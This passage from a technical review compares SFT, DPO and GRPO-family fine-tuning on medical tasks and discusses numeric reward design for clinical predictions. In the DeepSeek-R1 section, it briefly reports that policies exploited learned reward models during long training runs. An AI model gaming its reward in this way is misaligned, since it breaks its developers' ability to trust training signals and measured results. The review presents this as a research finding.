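- **Summarisation** meant condensing synthetic hospital discharge notes to two or three sentences. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5.
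- **Triage** used real messages from patients to Stanford clinics. The model had to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply (provider triage) and whether the message was urgent (urgency triage).
- **Simple classification** meant separating descriptions of urinary tract infections from descriptions of patients who had white blood cells in their urine but no symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases and physicians corrected them.

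The F1-score measures performance on triage and classification. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds.

| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama3: original, SFT, DPO | Mistral: original, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Correct exam answer | Random wrong option | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
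| Summarisation (rating) | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Provider triage (F1) | Physician's label | The other label | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Urgency triage (F1) | Physician's label | The other label | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| Simple classification (F1) | Physicians' label | The other label | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |

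DPO's gains over SFT in reasoning, summarisation and provider triage were statistically significant for both models. In urgency triage, only Llama3's gain was significant, and in simple classification neither model improved. Even after DPO, both models got most of the reasoning questions wrong.

DPO took about 2 to 4 times as much computing time as SFT, although the abstract gives the range as 2 to 3. A thousand training steps on summaries took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. Because DPO followed SFT, a hospital would need computing time for both.

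### What the triage scores conceal

Savage and colleagues give Mistral's F1-score for provider triage after SFT as 0.52 in the abstract but 0.58 in the results. An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also reported sensitivity and specificity, the shares of messages in each category that a model recognised. Those shares reproduce the provider F1-scores to within about 0.02 if about 70 per cent of the messages needed a physician and the score is for the rest, which a medical assistant could answer. Under these assumptions, Mistral's calculated score is 0.51, so 0.52 is almost certainly correct. Llama3's score is also 0.58, so the 0.58 given for Mistral may be a copying error.

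The same arithmetic changes what the urgency results mean. F1-scores calculated from the shares match all six reported scores to within 0.01 if about 15 per cent of the messages were urgent and the score measures how well a model recognises the *non-urgent* ones.

| Model | Urgent messages recognised | Non-urgent messages recognised | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, original | 89% | 70% | 0.81 |
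| Llama3, SFT | 76% | 69% | 0.79 |
| Llama3, DPO | 63% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Mistral, original | 63% | 85% | 0.88 |
| Mistral, SFT | 64% | 83% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, DPO | 76% | 78% | 0.85 |

The test set had 200 messages, of which about 30 would have been urgent. The original Llama3 would have missed about 3 of these, the SFT version 7 and the DPO version 11. The DPO version still had the best F1-score, and it cut the original's false alarms from about 53 to 17. With Mistral, DPO lowered the F1-score but reduced missed urgent messages from about 11 to 7. A clinic most worried about overlooking an emergency would therefore rank these models very differently than it would by F1-score.

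The improvement in provider triage is more solid. After DPO, the share of messages needing a physician that Llama3 correctly identified rose from 34 to 80 per cent, while its accuracy on the other messages fell from 99 to 84 per cent. Mistral improved from 25 to 64 per cent on the messages that needed a physician and fell from 95 to 89 per cent on the others.

### Do negative examples give deeper comprehension?

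Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, which is enough for easy classification, whereas DPO's negative examples help a model recognise more complex patterns. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from several others. The DPO models had additional training on the preferred answers, and no comparison group received the same amount of extra SFT. The search for good settings was also wider for DPO, because the researchers tried three values of β in addition to the four learning rates. They also didn't vary the rejected answers to see whether the gains depended on them.

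The pattern across tasks also gives the explanation little support. SFT had already brought simple classification to 0.97 or 0.98, so DPO had almost no room to improve it, whatever its mechanism. In triage, the rejected label adds no information, since a message that needs a physician is by definition not one for a medical assistant, yet provider triage showed one of the largest gains. In summarisation, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers and graded the results, so a model could raise its rating by writing more like GPT-4.

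The 2024 version included a fifth task, which the journal article omits. The models had to name the cause of a low blood sodium level from three laboratory values, in cases whose text was otherwise identical. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers with DPO did not teach these models to interpret the values. Llama3's macro-F1 was 0.18 before and after SFT and 0.27 after DPO, which was not a significant change, and Mistral's stayed at 0.16 after both. With three equally common diagnoses, a model that always gave the same one would score 0.17.

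All the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the study measures only how well the models generalise to new cases from those datasets. In triage, one physician labelled both the training and test sets and left out ambiguous messages, so the gains there show closer agreement with that physician on fairly clear cases.

Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that rejected answers matter. In Pan and colleagues' tests on general tasks, better preferred answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Rahman and colleagues applied DPO to a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. The average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.10 to 0.54, so a typical correct answer went from 1.1 to 1.7 times as probable as an incorrect one. Average accuracy on four medical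 tests rose only from 37.0 to 38.4 per cent. Rahman and colleagues concluded that DPO had sharpened distinctions the model could already make rather than adding knowledge. A model that small can store little knowledge, so the result may not hold for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Suppressing a bad habit in radiology reports

Rejected answers had a much clearer effect in a study of chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones, and models trained on their reports learn to describe a heart as "unchanged" without having been given any earlier scan. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 remove the comparisons from 19,806 reports. They used each edited report as the preferred answer and the radiologist's original as the rejected one.

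Most lines are the same in both versions of a report, and ordinary DPO penalises them in the rejected version even though they are correct. The researchers therefore also tried giving these shared lines half weight or no weight in the loss.

| Model | Lines per report that mention earlier scans | RadCliQ, an automatic error score (lower is better) | Reports with a major error, in an expert check of 33 |
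|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.34 | 1.39 | 64% |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 61% |
| DPO, full weight | 0.42 | 1.34 | 64% |
| DPO, half weight | 0.28 | 1.42 | 85% |
| DPO, no weight | 0.39 | 1.36 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while SFT on the same edited reports hardly reduced them. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the DPO loss itself is necessary. However, GPT-4 had removed only about 60 per cent of the comparisons from the training reports, reducing the lines that contained them from about 3 to 1.2 per report. The SFT model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, so it may have imitated its imperfect training data, and cleaner reports might have let SFT succeed as well. Preference pairs have a practical advantage here, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so DPO could still learn from the imperfect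 edits.

The reports did not become more accurate in other respects. SFT had by far the best RadCliQ score, and experts found major errors in 28 of the 33 reports they checked from the DPO version with the fewest invented comparisons, against 21 for the original model. The researchers did not try DPO after SFT, which might have combined the benefits of both.

### Nine ways to build pairs for medical images

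Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with SFT on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models that read medical images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine variants of DPO. In some variants, GPT-4o created the rejected answer by inserting false statements into the correct one, or the model wrote the rejected answer after seeing a degraded image. Another variant had the model write 20 answers and paired the one closest to the reference text with the one furthest from it. Others kept the answer the same and changed only the image, to teach the model to base its answer on the image.

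SFT on the same 10,000 examples raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about images from 38.7 to 41.0 per cent, while the DPO variants reached between 39.0 and 42.0 per cent. SFT raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy from 49.1 to 51.9 per cent, and the DPO variants reached between 49.6 and 53.2 per cent. Only the variant that used false statements from GPT-4o beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points respectively. No variant was consistently best at writing captions and radiology reports. On LLaVA-Med, all nine DPO variants were less accurate after five passes over the data than after three, while SFT's accuracy held steady.

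DPO also reduced severe misreadings of images, a benefit that accuracy alone doesn't show. A physician and a medical student rated 40 of LLaVA-Med's image captions and found severe misreadings in 82.5 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 90 per cent, which includes minor ones.) The figure was 85 per cent after SFT, but 50 per cent after DPO with GPT-4o's false statements. Minor misreadings rose from 7.5 to 30 per cent. Many errors therefore became less serious without disappearing, and only a fifth of the captions had none.

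Kim and colleagues then built pairs around four common errors: the wrong type of image, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and too vague a location. For a finding in the right lung, for example, GPT-4o changed "right" to "left" and kept the rest of the answer. DPO on 10,000 such pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy to 45.5 per cent, 3.5 points above the best of the nine variants. Near-identical answers evidently did not ruin training, although the researchers did not report whether the preferred answers became less likely. They also did not run SFT on the newly selected examples, so part of the gain may come from the choice of examples.

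### When a model's own errors all point one way

Pairs made from a model's own errors also target its weaknesses, but they can make it overcorrect. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) adapted small models to find 19 kinds of information in dental notes, such as medications, allergies and the stage of gum disease. The models ran inside the institution, so no patient data had to leave it. Dentists annotated 200 notes for training and 1,000 for testing.

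After SFT, most of the models found more of the information but also reported much that was not in the notes. The researchers built preference pairs by using the SFT model's mistakes on the training notes as rejected answers and the dentists' annotations as preferred answers. They applied DPO only to the five of the ten models that had done reasonably well after SFT.

| Model | Precision: original, SFT, DPO | Recall: original, SFT, DPO | F1: original, SFT, DPO |
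|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80, 0.62, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.90, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.73, 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.57, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.82, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52, 0.69, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.84, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.76, 0.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.62, 0.63, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.71, 0.65 | 0.43, 0.67, 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51, 0.58, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.02 |

Four of the five models improved overall, mainly because they reported far fewer false findings. After DPO, OLMo 2 largely kept the recall it had gained from SFT, but Qwen2.5 14B lost about three quarters of its gain, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended with slightly lower recall than the original models. Chuang and colleagues' claim that DPO largely preserved the gains in recall therefore does not hold for the two Qwen2.5 models or Llama 3.1 8B.

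The choice of pairs probably explains the loss. If most of a model's errors are false findings, the preferred answers contain less than the rejected ones, so DPO trains the model to report less in general. Gemma 2 9B was an extreme case, finding only 1 per cent of the information. Its precision was still 91 per cent, because the little it reported was usually right. Chuang and colleagues used the same training settings for every model and suggest that a poor match between model, pairs and settings may have caused the collapse.

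## How GRPO learns from groups of scored answers

Preference pairs made from a model's mistakes can push it too far in one direction, as happened with the dental notes, and a fixed set of pairs cannot correct this once the model has changed. GRPO avoids outdated pairs because at every step it compares new answers from the current model.

### One training step

For each prompt *x* in a batch, the policy samples a group of *G* answers, *y*₁ to *y_G*. A learned reward model or a rule then gives each answer a reward, *r*₁ to *r_G*. In the triage example, a rule could give 1 to an answer that names the recorded urgency level and 0 to any other. (Rules can also give partial credit for near misses, which is useful for numeric answers.) GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

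$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Because of this normalisation, adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all changes nothing. Every token of answer *i* receives the same advantage, *A_i*. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the objective that *DeepSeekMath* introduced:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

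$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}, \qquad D_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1$$

Here *h* stands for the prompt together with the answer's earlier tokens. The two sums average over the *n_i* tokens of each answer and then over the *G* answers. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy, π_θ, divided by its probability under π_old, the version that generated the answers. The clip function is PPO's limit on that ratio. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 when it was generated. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.36 if the answer's advantage is positive, and lowering it helps only down to 0.24 if the advantage is negative. Taking the minimum applies the limit only in the direction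 the advantage favours, so a token's probability can still move back if other updates have moved it the wrong way.

The last term, *D*, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model token by token. It depends on *u*, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, *u* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. This estimate is never negative, and its average over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward, as PPO usually does, so the advantages depend on the rewards alone.

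The cap matters only if developers make several updates with the same batch of answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the cap had no effect.

Giving every token in an answer the same advantage is crude. If a triage answer lists the right warning signs but then names the wrong level, GRPO will make both less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewarding each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This did better than a single reward at the end, but it requires a model that can judge individual steps.

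### Eight answers, two of them right

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question and two are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. In total, GRPO pushes the two right answers up (2 × 1.73) as much as it pushes the six wrong ones down (6 × 0.58).

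| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, which helps a model build on something it can seldom do. With clinical data, it can also reinforce a labelling error. If the recorded diagnosis is wrong and one answer in eight matches it, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes the other seven less likely even if they are correct.

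When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives 0/0, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to make the advantages zero. The group provides no information about which answers to prefer. Only the KL term, if there is one, still affects the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose answers all receive the same score, and such groups are common. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, the probability that all *G* answers are correct or all are wrong is *p^G* + (1 − *p*)*^G*. For a group of eight, this is 0.8 per cent when *p* is 0.5, but 66 per cent when *p* is 0.05. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted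 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44 per cent of the problems would have given no learning signal. The share fell to 32 per cent with groups of 16 and 17 per cent with groups of 64. The model always or never solved 11.2 per cent of the problems, and Bay and Yearick regard these as beyond the reach of any group size. That is slightly overstated, since a problem unsolved in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 1 per cent.

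They also calculated how large a group must be for its average update to come close to that of a very large group. A problem that the policy solves half the time needs 11 answers to reach 95 per cent of that update, while one that it solves 5 per cent of the time needs 69. Using a single group size for all prompts therefore gives too few answers for the hardest and easiest ones. GRPO's effect on prompts that the model never gets right depends on the model's existing knowledge, which a later section examines.

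### Biases from the two divisors, and Dr. GRPO

The GRPO objective divides by each answer's length and by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that each division biases training.

The first bias concerns length. In the example above, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.0058 per token, while a wrong answer of 400 tokens gets only −0.0014, so the policy can reduce its per-token penalty by making wrong answers longer. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this division causes some of the well-known growth in answer length during reinforcement learning, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division in five public implementations of PPO, although it isn't in PPO's formula.

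The second bias gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Their answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the scores in each group have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes both divisors. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both methods. Accuracy was similar, but under GRPO the answers kept getting longer after the rewards had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. For a model that replies with a single diagnosis or digit, the length divisor hardly matters, so the more important choice is whether to divide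 by the standard deviation.

A formula from Bay and Yearick makes the effect of that choice exact. Suppose *k* of the *G* answers are right. Let *g*₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, meaning the change in the weights that would make them more likely, and *g*₋ the same average over the wrong ones. The GRPO update for the prompt is then:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = \mathrm{SD}\cdot(g_+ - g_-), \qquad \mathrm{SD} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

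The standard deviation in the advantage's denominator thus also scales the update. The right answers contribute with a weight of *k*(*G* − *k*)/(*G*² SD), which simplifies to SD because SD² equals *k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*². Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update is SD²(*g*₊ − *g*₋). The formula assumes rewards of 1 and 0 and the first update on a fresh batch, and it leaves out the length divisor and the KL term.

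Despite the difficulty bias, evenly split groups produce the largest updates under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. A group with one right answer in eight has an update factor of 0.33 under GRPO, about two thirds of the 0.5 for an even split. Under Dr. GRPO the factors are 0.11 and 0.25, so the harder prompt counts for less than half as much. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate *p*, while GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. On that scale, raising a prompt's success rate from 5 to 6 per cent counts for more than twice as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent.

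Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. But they gave each simulated prompt its own parameter, so the simulation left out the way progress on one prompt helps or harms others in a language model. Dr. GRPO's updates are also at most half as large as GRPO's at the same learning rate, which may explain part of its lower success rate.

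### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, started from a failure to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent with a model of the same family and size. The developers dropped the KL term, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway, and kept the division by the standard deviation. They then added their changes one at a time:

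| Change | Effect | AIME 2024 score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper cap on the ratio from 1.20 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.80 | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Subtracts a growing penalty from answers of more than 16,384 tokens | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token in the group the same weight, whatever the length of its answer | 42 |
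| Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The cap is raised because the ordinary one holds back rare tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the cap applies, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its cap, which would be 1.08. The policy therefore tends to become more certain of what it already prefers, until the answers in a group are so nearly identical that GRPO can't learn from comparing them.

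Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, but each change was added to the earlier ones, and a different order might have changed their individual gains. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that dynamic sampling requires extra computation because the policy generates answers that are then discarded. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it required 3.5 times as many answers. DAPO's developers found that training still reached the same accuracy sooner, and they note that a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway.

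### Variants since DAPO

The Qwen team at Alibaba had a different problem when training larger models with GRPO. Some runs collapsed and did not recover, even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame the token-level ratio. GRPO rewards the whole answer but weights each token by its own ratio, which is noisy because it rests on a single sample. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. For three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it is the cube root of 1.08, or about 1.03. GSPO keeps or drops each answer as a whole.

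The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. In one 48-layer model, about a tenth of the experts active for the same answer changed after every update, and the token ratios fluctuated with them. GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old selection of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it. Zheng and colleagues used GSPO for the Qwen3 models.

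Their explanation may be only partly right. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with GSPO's cap on whole answers but without using the ratio as a weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, which suggests that the cap accounts for most of GSPO's benefit.

Researchers continue to use and modify these methods. *ACLArena* (2026) trains a model on a sequence of agent tasks and uses GSPO for all of them. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) uses DAPO without dynamic sampling, the change that had improved DAPO's results the most. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and amplifies the advantages on difficult prompts. *HISPO* (2026) computes ratios for segments of an answer, whereas GRPO computes them for each token and GSPO for the whole answer. Two studies that both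 name DAPO, or both name GRPO, may therefore have trained their models differently, so comparisons between them should start from the settings.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

With a group of two and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answer has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1, and if both are right or both wrong, the advantages are zero. In other words, the group either forms a preference pair or contributes nothing. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, used this case to connect the two methods. Leaving aside the KL term and the length divisor, the first update on a mixed pair is:

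$$\text{GRPO: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_w - g_l) \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,(g_w - g_l)$$

Here *g_w* and *g_l* are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and the worse answer, and σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. Both methods update the policy in the same direction but weight the update differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy separates the pair more clearly than the reference model does. GRPO's weight for a mixed pair is constant, but mixed pairs become rarer as the policy learns to answer a prompt reliably.

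*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to larger groups. For example, two right and six wrong answers form 12 pairs, and the GRPO update is a weighted average of the 12 pairwise gradients. Bay and Yearick's formula can be read the same way, because *g*₊ − *g*₋ is the average difference over all such pairs. The theorem requires rewards of 1 or 0 and no cap on the ratio.

GRPO and DPO share a direction but aren't equivalent. In GRPO, how strongly the policy learns to prefer one answer to another depends on the other answers in the group, whereas in DPO it depends only on the pair, the policy and the reference model. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives a counterexample to equivalence with four answers whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages differ by 2.0. If it contains all four, the advantages of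 the first two differ by only about 0.9.

To test how much large groups matter, Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using groups of 2 and of 16. Groups of 2 retained 98.1 per cent of the average performance with 12.5 per cent of the answers and 21 per cent of the training time. Some results fell further. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.8 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of 2, against 56.4 per cent with groups of 16. Wu and colleagues argue that small groups explore hard problems just as well when the total number of answers is the same, but in this experiment the small groups had only an eighth as many.

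Even with groups of two, GRPO differs from DPO in its on-policy sampling and external reward. *DeepSeekMath* isolated the effect of sampling with a simpler method, fine-tuning only on correct answers. Sampling those answers from the current policy at first gave results similar to sampling them from the original SFT model, but clearly better results later, once the policy had moved away from that model.

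A reward function can score answers that nobody anticipated, whereas a DPO label applies only to one pair of answers. GRPO can therefore keep training on the policy's new answers as the policy changes, but any flaw in the reward function can distort that training.

### Cost, memory and data

GRPO drops PPO's value network, which is about as large as the policy. This saves roughly half the memory for trained weights, gradients and optimiser data, although any reference and reward models still need memory. The value network is also hard to train, because the reward model typically gives a score only at the end of an answer, while the network has to predict that score at every token. Without a value network, GRPO needs several answers to each prompt to estimate its baseline.

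Most of the extra computation GRPO needs compared with DPO goes into generating answers. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, or about 9.2 million answers for one pass through the set. Building one DPO pair per question would take 288,000 answers, which developers could reuse in every later run. The difference in computation is smaller when groups are smaller or outputs are short, such as a diagnosis code.

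GRPO needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers or rejected ones. A hospital that has recorded an urgency level for every patient can use a simple rule to score the model's answers against those records. Discharge summaries are harder to score because no simple rule can tell a good one from a bad one, so developers have to train a reward model on data much like those used for DPO. For general requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled safe or unsafe.

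### DeepSeekMath

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on 776,000 mathematics examples. The reward came from a learned model, not directly from a rule, and β was 0.04. The training questions came from the areas covered by two English benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems).

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
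|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

*DeepSeekMath* classes the Chinese results as out-of-domain, together with tests in which the model could use programs, but all of these tests are mathematics. The SFT data included Chinese school problems, so the Chinese tests were out-of-domain only for the GRPO stage. In this report's terms, they come closest to an other-source test, and they do not show what happened to abilities outside mathematics. DeepSeek tested general knowledge and programming on the base model, before SFT and GRPO.

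In a further experiment, the model answered each question many times. GRPO made the most common answer right more often but did not increase the share of questions with at least one right answer. The researchers concluded that GRPO had made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, but had not improved its fundamental capabilities.

### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became famous through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT. They used only rules to calculate the reward, which had one part for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks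 because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs.

During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when a vote among several answers decided the result. The KL term constrained the model only weakly. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the term slowed the model's changes without keeping it close to its starting point. This matters for the later question of whether a KL term prevents forgetting.

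R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. For R1 itself, the researchers therefore alternated SFT and GRPO. The scores after each stage show what each contributed:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (GRPO only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 30.3 |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 17.8 |
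| After GRPO, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 28.2 |
| After SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 24.9 |
| After GRPO on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 30.1 |

Both GRPO stages of R1 raised all three scores. The first stage did not target instruction following and barely improved it, but it raised the score on factual questions by more than 10 points. In the second stage, the researchers used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit the reward model.

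Liu and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about crediting such progress to reinforcement learning. First, the base model behind R1-Zero already stopped to check its own work in some passages, a behaviour that had seemed to emerge during training. Second, a poor starting point can make gains look large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests without any special prompt format, but 0.0 per cent with the format used for R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning in that format would first have to restore an ability the model already had. To measure what GRPO adds in any field, researchers need to compare the trained model with the original under the prompt that suits the original best.

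## Rewards for numeric answers

The reward rules used to train DeepSeek-R1 only had to check whether a mathematical answer was right. A predicted drug dose or laboratory value can also be nearly right, so developers who train with GRPO have to decide how much reward to give an answer that is close.

Exact match is often too strict. *MEDCALC-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 10.01786 millilitres per minute. An answer of 10.0 is accurate enough for clinical use, but exact match scores it zero, the same as an answer of 500. If every answer in a group scores zero, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

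The obvious alternative, using the negative of the error as the reward, has two problems. The same error can matter much more for one quantity than for another. Being off by 2 hardly matters for a dose in the hundreds, but for a blood potassium level it could be the difference between health and an emergency. The error also has no upper limit, so the penalty for a single answer can be arbitrarily large.

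### Bands, steps and continuous scores

Most numeric rewards are compromises between these two. A tolerance band gives 1 to any answer within a set distance of the true value and 0 to all others. Graded steps add partial credit. In a comparison on fertility records, described in a later section, the predicted dose of a fertility drug earned 1 if within 25 units of the true dose, 0.5 if within 50, and 0 otherwise. A continuous score falls smoothly as the error grows. One example is 1/(1 + error/25), which is 1 for a perfect dose and 0.5 for a dose 25 units off.

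Suppose the true dose is 225 and the policy samples 225, 200, 175, 150 and 300. The graded rule gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, so the advantages are +1.12, +1.12, 0, −1.12 and −1.12. Other rewards would give the same five answers different advantages:

| Dose | Error | Exact match | Band of 25 units | Graded steps | Minus the error | 1/(1 + error/25) |
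|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0 | +2.00 | +1.22 | +1.12 | +1.54 | +1.89 |
| 200 | 25 | −0.50 | +1.22 | +1.12 | +0.69 | +0.12 |
| 175 | 50 | −0.50 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| 150 | 75 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.12 | −1.03 | −0.77 |
| 300 | 75 | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.12 | −1.03 | −0.77 |

The graded rule gives 225 and 200 the same reward, which is sensible if doctors would accept either. All of these rewards also score 150 and 300 equally, although a dose that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low.

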